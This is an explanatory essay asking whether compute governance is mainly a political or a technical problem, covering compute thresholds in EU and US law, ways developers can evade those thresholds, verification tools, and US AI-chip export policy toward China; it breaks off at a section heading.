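# Is compute governance mainly a political problem or a technical one?

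## What compute governance is, and what it means to call it a political problem

Compute governance means using control over chips, data centres or cloud services to observe, steer or limit the development of artificial intelligence. "Compute" means the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. Governments already do this in modest ways. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, the European Union puts extra duties on developers whose models took very large amounts of compute to train, and several countries give researchers subsidised time on public supercomputers. Some proposals go much further, up to an international regime under which the United States and China could each check that the other was not secretly training a dangerous system.

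Most of the bolder proposals have not been implemented, and writers disagree about why. Some blame politics, law and weak institutions, and regard the technology as mostly ready. Others answer that the checks an international regime would rely on do not yet exist. The answer affects whether people who want such a regime should focus on persuading governments or on building devices.

### Why chips are the target

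Developers need data, algorithms and compute to build an AI system. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone who holds a copy can make another. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects and hard to make. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other inputs: outsiders can detect it, owners can exclude people from it, anyone can count it, and very few firms produce it.

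The chips in question are AI chips, which are data-centre processors designed for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's H100 and its later H200 and Blackwell lines. Sastry and colleagues estimate that they made up only about one in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022. Weapons use different chips. In the interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim, a lead author of the survey, remarks that the chips in tanks and rockets are closer to the one in a washing machine.

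Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so much hardware and power. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. An American executive order of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 chip can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second, and Sastry and colleagues assume that it sustains 30 per cent of that in practice. At this rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 94 million chip-hours, enough to keep 20,000 chips busy for more than six months. A cluster of that size, which was large for 2023, draws over 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and needs a building, a grid connection and permits. A determined state could still put it underground or inside another industrial plant, and a satellite image of a data centre does not show what its machines are computing.

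People can be excluded from using chips because a chip can serve only so many users at once and whoever holds it can unplug it. Computing power can also be measured, because chips have published specifications. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed gives a fair estimate of what their owner could train, and no comparable estimate exists for human talent.

The fourth property, concentration, comes from the supply chain. According to figures from between 2020 and early 2024, Nvidia designed over 90 per cent of the graphics processors in data centres, the type of chip that most AI developers use. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricated most of the advanced chips. In 2020 it had about 90 per cent of the contract market at the leading edge, and Samsung had the rest. TSMC relied on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest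 patterns onto silicon. After assembly and testing, the chips go to data centres, where AI companies own them or, more often, rent time on them from a cloud provider. Outside China the main providers were Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A government that can influence any of these steps can influence everyone downstream.

None of this is permanent. Each year, better algorithms reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, engineers are learning to split one training run across several sites, and export restrictions give China a reason to build its own supply chain. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable systems should still need the most compute as long as adding compute keeps improving performance. So compute governance is better at controlling frontier systems than systems that can do what the frontier could two years ago.

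### Three uses

Sastry and colleagues sort the uses of compute governance into visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility means knowing who is building what. The 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required American developers to tell the government about training runs above a set compute threshold, and owners of very large clusters to report their locations. A registry that tracked each AI chip from factory to data centre would serve the same purpose, as would know-your-customer rules, which require cloud providers to identify who is renting their machines.

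Allocation means changing who gets compute. Governments can do this by providing public supercomputers for academics, or through export controls, which forbid sales abroad or require a licence for them. A more drastic idea is a "compute reserve", in which governments would buy most new AI chips at market prices and release them slowly, much as a central bank manages money, to set the pace of AI development.

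Enforcement means preventing or punishing violations, and some of it could be built into the hardware. A chip might stop working when its digital licence expired. A very large training run might need cryptographic signatures from several parties before it could start. The locks on nuclear weapons are a precedent for this.

The three uses have very different technical requirements. A reporting duty needs a form and an office to receive it. Export controls need customs officers and lists of products. Hardware enforcement, which Sastry and colleagues call "highly speculative", needs chips that nobody sells. Whether the technology is ready therefore depends on the use.

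### The claim and its rival

The clearest statement of the political view is in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024), an article by three Harvard Law School researchers published on Lawfare, a legal and national-security site. It ends by assuring legislators that "the main constraint on regulatory innovation is political, not technological, feasibility." The article supports the claim about political feasibility better than the claim about technological feasibility. It discusses privacy rights, French resentment of American rules and the difficulty of bringing in China, but says little about how the mechanisms for checking what chips are doing would work. It calls these mechanisms "near-term technology" and elsewhere adds the proviso "if the technology proves feasible".

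Others have stated more carefully what the claim covers. Sastry and colleagues write that society could monitor and restrict compute "should it choose to do so", but they also list much unfinished research. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that human inspectors inside AI companies would be enough, without the futuristic chips.

The contrary view is that governments could be willing to govern compute and still lack the tools. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the mechanisms a treaty would most need are the least mature. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, reports that many of the relevant devices have yet to be built or seriously tested by people trying to break them.

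Hardly anyone on the technical side thinks that engineering alone would be enough to govern compute. interface's *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, which summarises a paper by more than thirty researchers, describes the necessary tools as often "underdeveloped or nonexistent", but it also warns that a purely technical approach is unlikely to succeed. The dispute is over which obstacle, if removed, would do most to bring about a governance regime.

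### Four kinds of obstacle

If "political" covers almost anything that people could decide differently, the claim that compute governance is a political problem is true but not very interesting. Distinguishing political obstacles from three other kinds makes the claim testable.

An obstacle is technical when nobody can build the required technology, or when an opponent can defeat it. For example, one proposal would let American firms export AI chips that connect at high speed to only a few others, so that buyers could run AI systems but not assemble the huge clusters that train them. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, favour exploring the idea but say such chips "do not exist today".

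An obstacle is political when people with the power to adopt or block a rule do not want it. Baker and colleagues cite 2024 reporting that technology lobbyists appear to have turned the US Congress away from regulating AI by arguing that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. In an international example, France's AI Commission complained that the US executive order reinforced American dominance.

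A legal obstacle exists when a regulator lacks the authority to act, or when someone else's right prevents it from acting. Bernabei and colleagues cite the FBI's 2016 demand that Apple help unlock a terrorism suspect's iPhone, which Apple challenged in court. A regulator that wanted to read usage records from privately owned chips could face a similar legal challenge.

The fourth kind is institutional, meaning that no existing body can administer the rule. An international regime would need inspectors whom rival states trusted with commercial secrets, and an organisation to employ them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model, took a long time to set up. The United States proposed international control of nuclear material in 1946, but discussions began in earnest only after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in 1953. States finished negotiating the agency's statute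 in 1956, and it came into force in 1957.

These categories overlap. A legislature can supply a missing legal power if it wants to, and an agency often lacks staff because politicians chose not to fund it. Devices can also be missing because nobody paid for them. Classifying an obstacle by what would have to change first makes the distinction clearer. If a government wants a rule and a court will not allow it, the obstacle is legal, regardless of how the law came about.

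### Two questions to ask of each case

Two counterfactual questions do most of the sorting:

1. Would perfect technology have produced the rule, with politics unchanged?
2. Would willing governments have managed with the technology they had?

"Perfect" means that the device works, resists tampering and reveals only what the rule requires. "Willing" means that the people in charge want the rule and will provide the money and favours it ordinarily takes. The answers combine in four ways.

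| | Willing governments would have managed | Willing governments would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Perfect technology would not have produced the rule** | The obstacle was not technical | The rule needed both changes |
| **Perfect technology would have produced the rule** | Either change was enough | The obstacle was technical |

If compute governance is mainly a political problem, most cases should fall in the top-left cell. But that cell also includes legal and institutional failures, because even a perfect chip can't make up for a missing statute or a lack of inspectors. Deciding whether a case there is political therefore also requires checking who wanted the rule. If a government wanted it but lacked the authority or staff, it is premature to call the failure political.

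The Apple dispute illustrates the first question. Before the court heard the case, the FBI paid an outside party to break into the phone. This solved the Bureau's technical problem but left open whether a government could compel a company to help.

Counterfactuals are guesses, and the good ones are based on what the parties did when the technology was available, or on a similar rule that passed somewhere else.

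### An example with invented numbers

An example with invented probabilities makes the idea of a binding constraint more exact. Suppose a regime needs both working verification (a way for one party to tell whether another is keeping to a rule) and a political agreement to use it. If the first has a probability of 0.6, the second has a probability of 0.1, and they are independent, the regime has a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

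Perfect technology would raise the first number to 1 and the probability of the regime to 0.10. Doubling the probability of agreement instead, without improving the technology, would give 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Politics is the binding constraint here because the regime can never be more likely than the agreement, however good the devices become.

Even though politics is the tighter constraint, the next dollar may be better spent on research. Research that raised technical readiness from 0.6 to 0.9 would add 0.03 to the overall chance of success, the same as raising the political odds from 0.10 to 0.15. If the research is cheap and the political odds can't be raised, research is the better use of the money.

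The weak point in the calculation is its assumption that the political and technical problems are independent. States may refuse an agreement because they could not check whether others were complying. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, write that the political feasibility of agreements can depend on whether states can verify them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published their report, adds that countries might decline to bind their own companies unless they can see rivals doing the same. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that good verification could even help bring agreements about.

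Suppose the overall chance of agreement is still 0.1, but it is 0.15 if verification works and 0.025 if it does not (0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.10). The chance of a working regime is then 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, and perfect technology raises it to 0.15. The gain from engineering is now 0.06 instead of 0.04 because better devices also make agreement more likely. Nobody has measured how strong the real effect is, and in some cases better technology could even make agreement less likely. Sastry and colleagues note that more transparency might in certain cases intensify a race, and a chip that a foreign regulator can switch off gives opponents of a deal something new to object to.

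Politics also affects the technology, because governments that want an agreement pay for the research. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter saying that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to deliberately slow frontier AI development, and asking the US government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026). In the first version of the example, if doubling the political odds also brought in enough money to raise readiness from 0.6 to 0.8, the regime's chance of success would be 0.16 instead of 0.12.

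Willing governments can also make do with cruder tools. Scher and Thiergart judge that the great majority of the methods they review need years of research, but they are hopeful because physical access can often substitute for devices that are not yet available. If inspectors are allowed to enter a data centre and count the chips, for example, the chips do not need to report their own location. How much technology a regime needs therefore depends partly on how much intrusion the parties will accept.

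The two questions therefore need tighter wording. "With politics unchanged" must mean that the parties want the same things as before but can decide differently once they see what their rivals are doing. The lobbyists, for example, argue that safety rules would give China the lead. A legislator who sincerely believed this might vote for the rules if reliable checks showed that Chinese developers were under the same limits, so the obstacle for that legislator was technical. A company that does not want the cost would oppose the rules anyway and find another argument.

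The second question must specify a date, because the tools available to governments change over time. Willing governments may use the tools that exist on that date as intrusively as they like, but they cannot use what a laboratory might deliver five years later. If they could have funded a device earlier and chose not to, the reason it is missing is political, but a government that finally wants it will still have to wait.

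## Compute thresholds in law: the EU AI Act and American rules

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on a developer. Lawmakers like thresholds because a developer can work out how much compute a model will use before training begins, when nobody can yet test its capabilities. The EU, California and New York have put thresholds into law, so this part of compute governance did not require new technology. It is less clear that the thresholds cover the models lawmakers meant to regulate.

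### How to calculate the figure

For language models, the usual estimate is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words in its training text. Processing one token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more operations, for a total of about six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is just under the EU threshold of 10²⁵, and another two trillion tokens would put it over.

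The developer knows both inputs, but an outsider usually has to estimate compute from the hardware. If H100 chips sustain 30 per cent of their peak speed, this run takes about 8.4 million chip-hours. An inspector who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 40 per cent would calculate 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 ask developers for an estimate accurate to within 30 per cent, so an acceptable estimate for this run could also fall on either side of the threshold. Errors of this size would hardly matter for a model at ten times the threshold.

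### The European Act

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Council and the Parliament added one, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. In the last weeks of negotiation in 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. The compromise had two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties, and the Act presumes such risk when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

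A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. It must also reduce risks including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to the Commission's summary as reported in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption. The provider can argue that its model is harmless despite the compute, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as test results or the number of users.

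These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, and The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The delay to the AI Act reported in 2026 concerns other duties, those for "high-risk" systems. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 where the system is part of a regulated product, partly because the European standards bodies had twice missed deadlines for the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. While the amendment was still under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that it did not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Raposo, who thinks the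 Act overregulates, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment mainly bought Brussels time.

The Commission's AI Office has begun to use those powers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. Before it gained these powers in August, the EU had asked for months to see Anthropic's Mythos model and had to wait until the company agreed.

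The AI Office is short of staff, however. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that it added 38 people for the start of enforcement, while the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 for general-purpose models alone by 2030. By October the Commission was facing criticism at home over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). When Brussels fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs, and any large fine on an American AI company would risk the same response.

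Nobody independently checks the compute figures that these rules depend on. Ansari finds that the EU and the American order of 2023 both relied on developers' own reports, with no technical way to tell whether a figure was accurate or a training run had gone unreported. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, makes the same complaint and calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use. Chips that counted their own operations would help, but the Commission has cruder methods. It can question a company's staff, and cloud providers already record chip-hours for billing. Those records leave out chips that the developer owns, and nobody combines the totals from different providers.

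### An order, a veto and two state laws

The American executive order of October 2023 set its main reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times higher than the European one. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The order also covered any single data centre whose machines shared a fast network and had a combined peak speed above 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips. Ansari concludes that the order showed that compute reporting was administratively workable, although nobody tested it on a developer that had a reason to conceal information.

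The order lapsed because a new president did not want it, and even perfect metering of every chip would not have saved it. Congress had passed no statute on frontier models, so President Trump could end the reporting duty with just a signature.

California's SB 1047 is a harder case because the stated objection to it was partly technical. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to hire outside auditors and to be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue over severe harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress. Anthropic, after winning amendments, judged that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September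 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

That is a weakness of thresholds, but it probably did not decide the bill's fate. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the threshold from 2027. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ threshold but places a lighter burden on companies. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, protects whistleblowers, and caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Its heavier duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In Newsom's defence, a crude threshold does less damage when it triggers a duty to publish than when it triggers audits and lawsuits. But if that was his concern, it was a reason to prefer a milder law, and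 how mild to make it was a political choice.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law.

### Washington against the states

The federal government may block the state laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

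Later proposals combined limits on state laws with new federal duties for AI developers. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would stop states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. One safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would go further by imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

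Overriding the states was also a main aim of the industry's campaign spending. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, started in August 2025 with around $100 million. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported that its backers wanted to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, supported stronger safeguards. AI committees on both sides spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

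The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million in support. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for the race, out of $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all the primaries. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and the side that favoured regulation had spent nearly twice as much. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether voters disliked the law. In the general election, most Republicans whom either network backed also lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

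The companies spent this money to influence who writes the rules and at which level of government, which shows where they saw the danger to themselves. At least one state has also gone to court. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging in the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards.

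### How a fixed number loses its grip

The technical case against thresholds is that training compute is a poor and worsening guide to what a model can do, partly because algorithms improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024, from language models of 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that once took 10²⁵ FLOP would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ two years later. Epoch's range of five to fourteen months gives anything from about 3.6 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁴, and the estimate predates today's reasoning models. Even at the slow end, a law that still sets its threshold at 10²⁵ after two years would not cover a new model that reached the same ability with this smaller amount of compute.

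Sastry and colleagues count better hardware as a second source of erosion. Cheaper chips bring more companies under the law because more of them can afford 10²⁵ FLOP, whereas better algorithms let companies stay below the threshold.

At the same time, the largest runs keep growing. Ansari cites a doubling of frontier training compute about every six months, or a sixteenfold increase in two years. A threshold that covered only a handful of leading models when legislators chose it would then cover many ordinary ones. This is why Erben and colleagues, whose proposal Ansari reports, want the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶. But to keep covering models with a fixed dangerous ability, the EU would have to lower it. Legislators have to decide whether they want to track the leading models or that ability before they can update the threshold.

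Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, weakens the link further. Suppose the model with 100 billion parameters writes 5 trillion tokens of training text for a student with 10 billion. Training the student takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10¹² = 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 10²⁴ FLOP. Even if the law counts both, the total is 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eighth of the European threshold, and the student may keep much of the teacher's ability. New York's legislators tried to deal with this in the version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million.

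Distillation is one of four loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos describe in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). Two others are fine-tuning an existing model and enlarging a model after its first training run. Careful drafting can close both, and SB 53 already counts later fine-tuning towards a model's total compute.

The fourth loophole is harder to close because it involves no further training. A developer can improve a model's performance by using more compute at inference, when the model answers, so that it reasons at greater length or makes many attempts and keeps the best. If the model with 100 billion parameters makes a thousand attempts at a problem, each a million tokens long, it uses about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is one 45,000th of its training compute, yet it may solve a problem that a single short attempt would not. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of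 threshold laws, found that they all attach their duties to training compute alone.

Simply adding inference to the total wouldn't work either, because total inference compute mostly reflects how popular a model is. A weak chatbot with a hundred million users would use far more compute than a strong model that one group was using to design a pathogen.

### Splitting a run

A developer can also hide the size of a training run by dividing it. In an example from RAND, a run of 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP becomes 58 runs of 10²² each. The developer can do the runs in sequence, starting each from the partly trained model from the last one and using a different cloud account or provider. Or many accounts can train copies in parallel and merge their results from time to time. Bank customers do something similar when they break a large deposit into small ones to avoid a report.

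Unlike distillation, splitting training into smaller runs does not reduce the total compute. The European and Californian rules count all the compute that went into a model, however many runs it took, so 58 small runs legally count as one large run. Splitting therefore helps a developer only if nobody notices that the runs belong to the same model.

Training over many sites raises the same problem with physical hardware. The 2023 order's rule for clusters applied to machines in one data centre, so two linked sites with 60,000 H100s each would both have escaped it. Slow links between sites used to make such arrangements impractical, but Ansari reports that startups have now trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the European threshold,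 so these demonstrations are still far from the frontier. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the newest methods could allow frontier-scale training on scattered hardware. It recommends that governments register clusters as well as regulate models, and that they actively look for hidden runs. A law-abiding company can add up the compute it uses across its data centres, so distributed training is a problem only when developers conceal what they are doing.

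### Hooker's criticism and the first-filter reply

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, makes many of these points in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to justify a fixed threshold. Small recent models often outperform much larger old ones. Techniques applied after training add abilities that a count of training compute doesn't capture, and researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. A threshold will therefore miss some dangerous models and burden some harmless ones. If governments insist on using compute, Hooker would prefer a threshold that changes with the field, such as one covering a top percentile of each year's models, combined with other measures of risk.

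Defenders of thresholds concede most of the facts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) presents the threshold as an initial filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. On this view, the number has to be easy to apply, available early and right often enough that regulators do not waste their time or miss the most important cases, but it does not have to measure danger. Pistillo and Villalobos likewise say that the main attraction of thresholds is that they make it easy to pick out potentially dangerous systems in advance, "albeit imperfectly". *Beyond Training* accepts thresholds as a pre-screen, but not as a way to govern a model after training.

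The strength of this reply depends on the law's purpose. As long as new abilities appear first in the largest models, a threshold gives a government early warning, and it has had two years to prepare by the time an eighth of the compute is enough. But if the aim is to keep an ability out of most people's hands, the threshold stops working once training a model with that ability takes little compute. Hooker's percentile would not fix this, because it would always cover the same share of models, even in a year when most of them were dangerous.

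Another proposal is to count "effective compute", which is the actual FLOP multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. If methods were eight times as efficient as in a reference year, a training run of 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP would count as 10²⁵. The factor is hard to set because it varies from task to task, and the companies that know most about it treat their methods as trade secrets.

### Slow lawmaking and missing tools

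Algorithmic progress is a problem for compute thresholds mostly because the law is slow to change. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without new legislation, through a delegated act that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects, but the Act contains no automatic formula or timetable for doing so. In California, the legislature has to amend SB 53 to change its threshold, although a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027. Lowering the threshold would also be politically unwelcome, even with perfect information about algorithmic efficiency, because at 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP the European law would cover many more companies, including European ones that governments wanted to protect in 2023.

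The limits are technical for distillation and inference, because a count of training operations doesn't measure what a model learned from another model or what it can do with more time to reason, and political will can't change that. Regulators need to test the finished model and repeat the tests as people find new ways to use it. Such tests exist, though they are imperfect. The EU Act already requires them above the threshold and lets the Commission designate models below it, but the Commission needs staff to find out which smaller models deserve attention.

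Hidden training runs are also a technical problem, but how serious a problem depends on who is hiding them. OpenAI or Google would find it hard to conceal a frontier run from a regulator that could demand cloud bills and question employees under threat of a fine. A willing government with enough staff could therefore do much of the enforcement against such companies with existing tools. A foreign state that trained a model on its own chips, in buildings no inspector could enter, could report any compute figure it liked.

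## Selling AI chips to China: competition and lobbying

US officials cannot inspect what is running in Chinese data centres, but they can block chip sales to China without any new technology. A company needs a licence from the Commerce Department to ship a controlled chip there, and the department can refuse. Smuggling and cloud rental weaken any ban, but whether the government wants a ban is a separate question. American policy moved from a near-ban in 2022 to licensed sales of a powerful chip in 2026, and Congress is now trying to partly reverse that change.

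### From a fixed limit to the H200

According to *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026), the United States tried to stay one or two generations ahead of China in key technologies before 2022. In 2018, for example, the first Trump administration withheld only the newest manufacturing equipment from Chinese chipmakers. The Biden administration dropped this approach in October 2022. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the country would keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips.

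Under the 2022 rule, officials scored a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100, its standard AI chip until that year, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and so scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculates just as fast but exchanges data at only 400 gigabytes a second, and sold it to China legally.

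In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the condition about links, which brought the A800 under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 148 × 16 = 2,368, less than half the limit. But the H20 reads from its memory faster than the much stronger H100, and memory speed matters a great deal for inference, when a finished model is answering users. China could therefore still buy a chip that was good for inference, though poor for training. Officials had created these loopholes by the way they drafted the rule, and they could close one by redrafting it, though that took them a year.

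The second Trump administration restricted the H20 in April 2025, which led Nvidia to write off $4.5 billion. In July the company announced that the government had promised to grant licences. S&P Global notes that on 2 July the Commerce Department had also lifted restrictions on chip-design software that it had imposed in May. The state of the trade talks with Beijing had changed since April, although the H20 was still the same chip. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, objected in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick defended the sales by calling the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip.

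In August 2025 Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from these chips in China in return for the licences. The US Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state, and the Supreme Court has read the ban strictly. In 1998 it struck down a harbour tax on exports because the amount depended on the value of the cargo rather than the port services used. A percentage of sales looks much more like that tax than like a fee for a service. A 2018 statute also bars the Commerce Department from charging for licence applications. The administration could argue that the companies volunteered, but they did so to get the licences. Nvidia and AMD were also the companies best placed to sue, but they had a reason not to because they wanted the sales.

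In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, with the government taking 25 per cent. The administration then arranged to collect its share as an import tariff when the chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan, which avoided taxing exports directly. The legal obstacle in this case therefore concerned how the government could profit from the sales, and its power to block them was not in doubt.

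The H200 scores 15,824, more than three times the 2023 limit and more than six times the H20's score. Phillips-Robins (2025) points out in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* that Trump seems to have received nothing in return for allowing H200 sales to China. He had won a trade truce from President Xi Jinping in October without offering any chips, and he allowed the sales six weeks later.

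The government kept its licence requirement. The Commerce Department can set the number of chips and an expiry date for each licence, and officials can revoke a licence at any time. The State, Energy and Defense departments also weigh in. In January 2026 the administration issued a rule that let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as Nvidia sold in the United States. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that this could be as many as 2 million chips. The administration granted licences in May, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

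Citing unnamed sources, Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that Trump approved curbs on Nvidia's sales to China three times and that Lutnick stalled them. If the account is right, the curbs were held up because Lutnick, a cabinet secretary, did not want them and the president did not overrule him.

### The argument for selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long favoured looser controls, and the industry has a serious case for them. Chinese developers who buy Nvidia chips write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and switching to another chip means rewriting and retesting it. Each sale also takes a customer away from Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, which loses the money and the feedback that would help it improve. A ban removes Huawei's strongest competitor from its home market. It also deprives Nvidia of money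 it could have spent on research. *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China* put the possible Chinese sales at up to $50 billion over a year. Nvidia spent about a tenth of its revenue on research in its 2025 financial year, and at that rate $50 billion in sales would fund about $5 billion of research.

The point about research money is the weakest part of the argument. Nvidia has had more trouble getting enough chips made than finding buyers. If another customer would take the same chip at a similar price, not selling it to China changes who gets it and costs Nvidia little. Nvidia loses significant revenue only on chips that nobody else wants, or that it could have made in addition to those it sells elsewhere.

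It is harder to judge whether bans speed up Chinese chipmaking. Phillips-Robins replies that much of China's drive to build its own supply chain would have happened anyway, because it began long before the United States restricted AI chips. Huawei does not expect to match the H200 until late 2027. Phillips-Robins cites estimates that American firms would make at least 20 times as many chips as Chinese firms in 2025, adjusted for performance, and at least 50 times as many in 2026. The gap would probably not be widening if the ban were already giving Chinese producers a large push. But US restrictions on the machines China needs to make chips could hide such an effect, and new factories take years to build.

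Outsiders disagree about how many AI chips Huawei can make. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could produce 200,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000.

A rough calculation shows how much Chinese chip production the dependence strategy would have to prevent. The H200 has about 32 per cent more processing power than Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C. Assuming all of Huawei's chips were 910Cs, its 2025 output was equivalent to between 150,000 and 600,000 H200s. If China bought 2 million H200s and Huawei lost a year of production at the higher figure, China would still gain the equivalent of 1.4 million H200s. To leave China with less compute in the long run, the sales would have to reduce later Chinese production by more than that.

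They might, over a decade. How much weight to give that possibility depends on when one expects the important AI systems to arrive. Someone who expects the contest to be decided in the next two or three years should care most about the chips China has now, while someone who expects it to last twenty years should worry more about which country's chips and software the rest of the world will use.

### Beijing moves too

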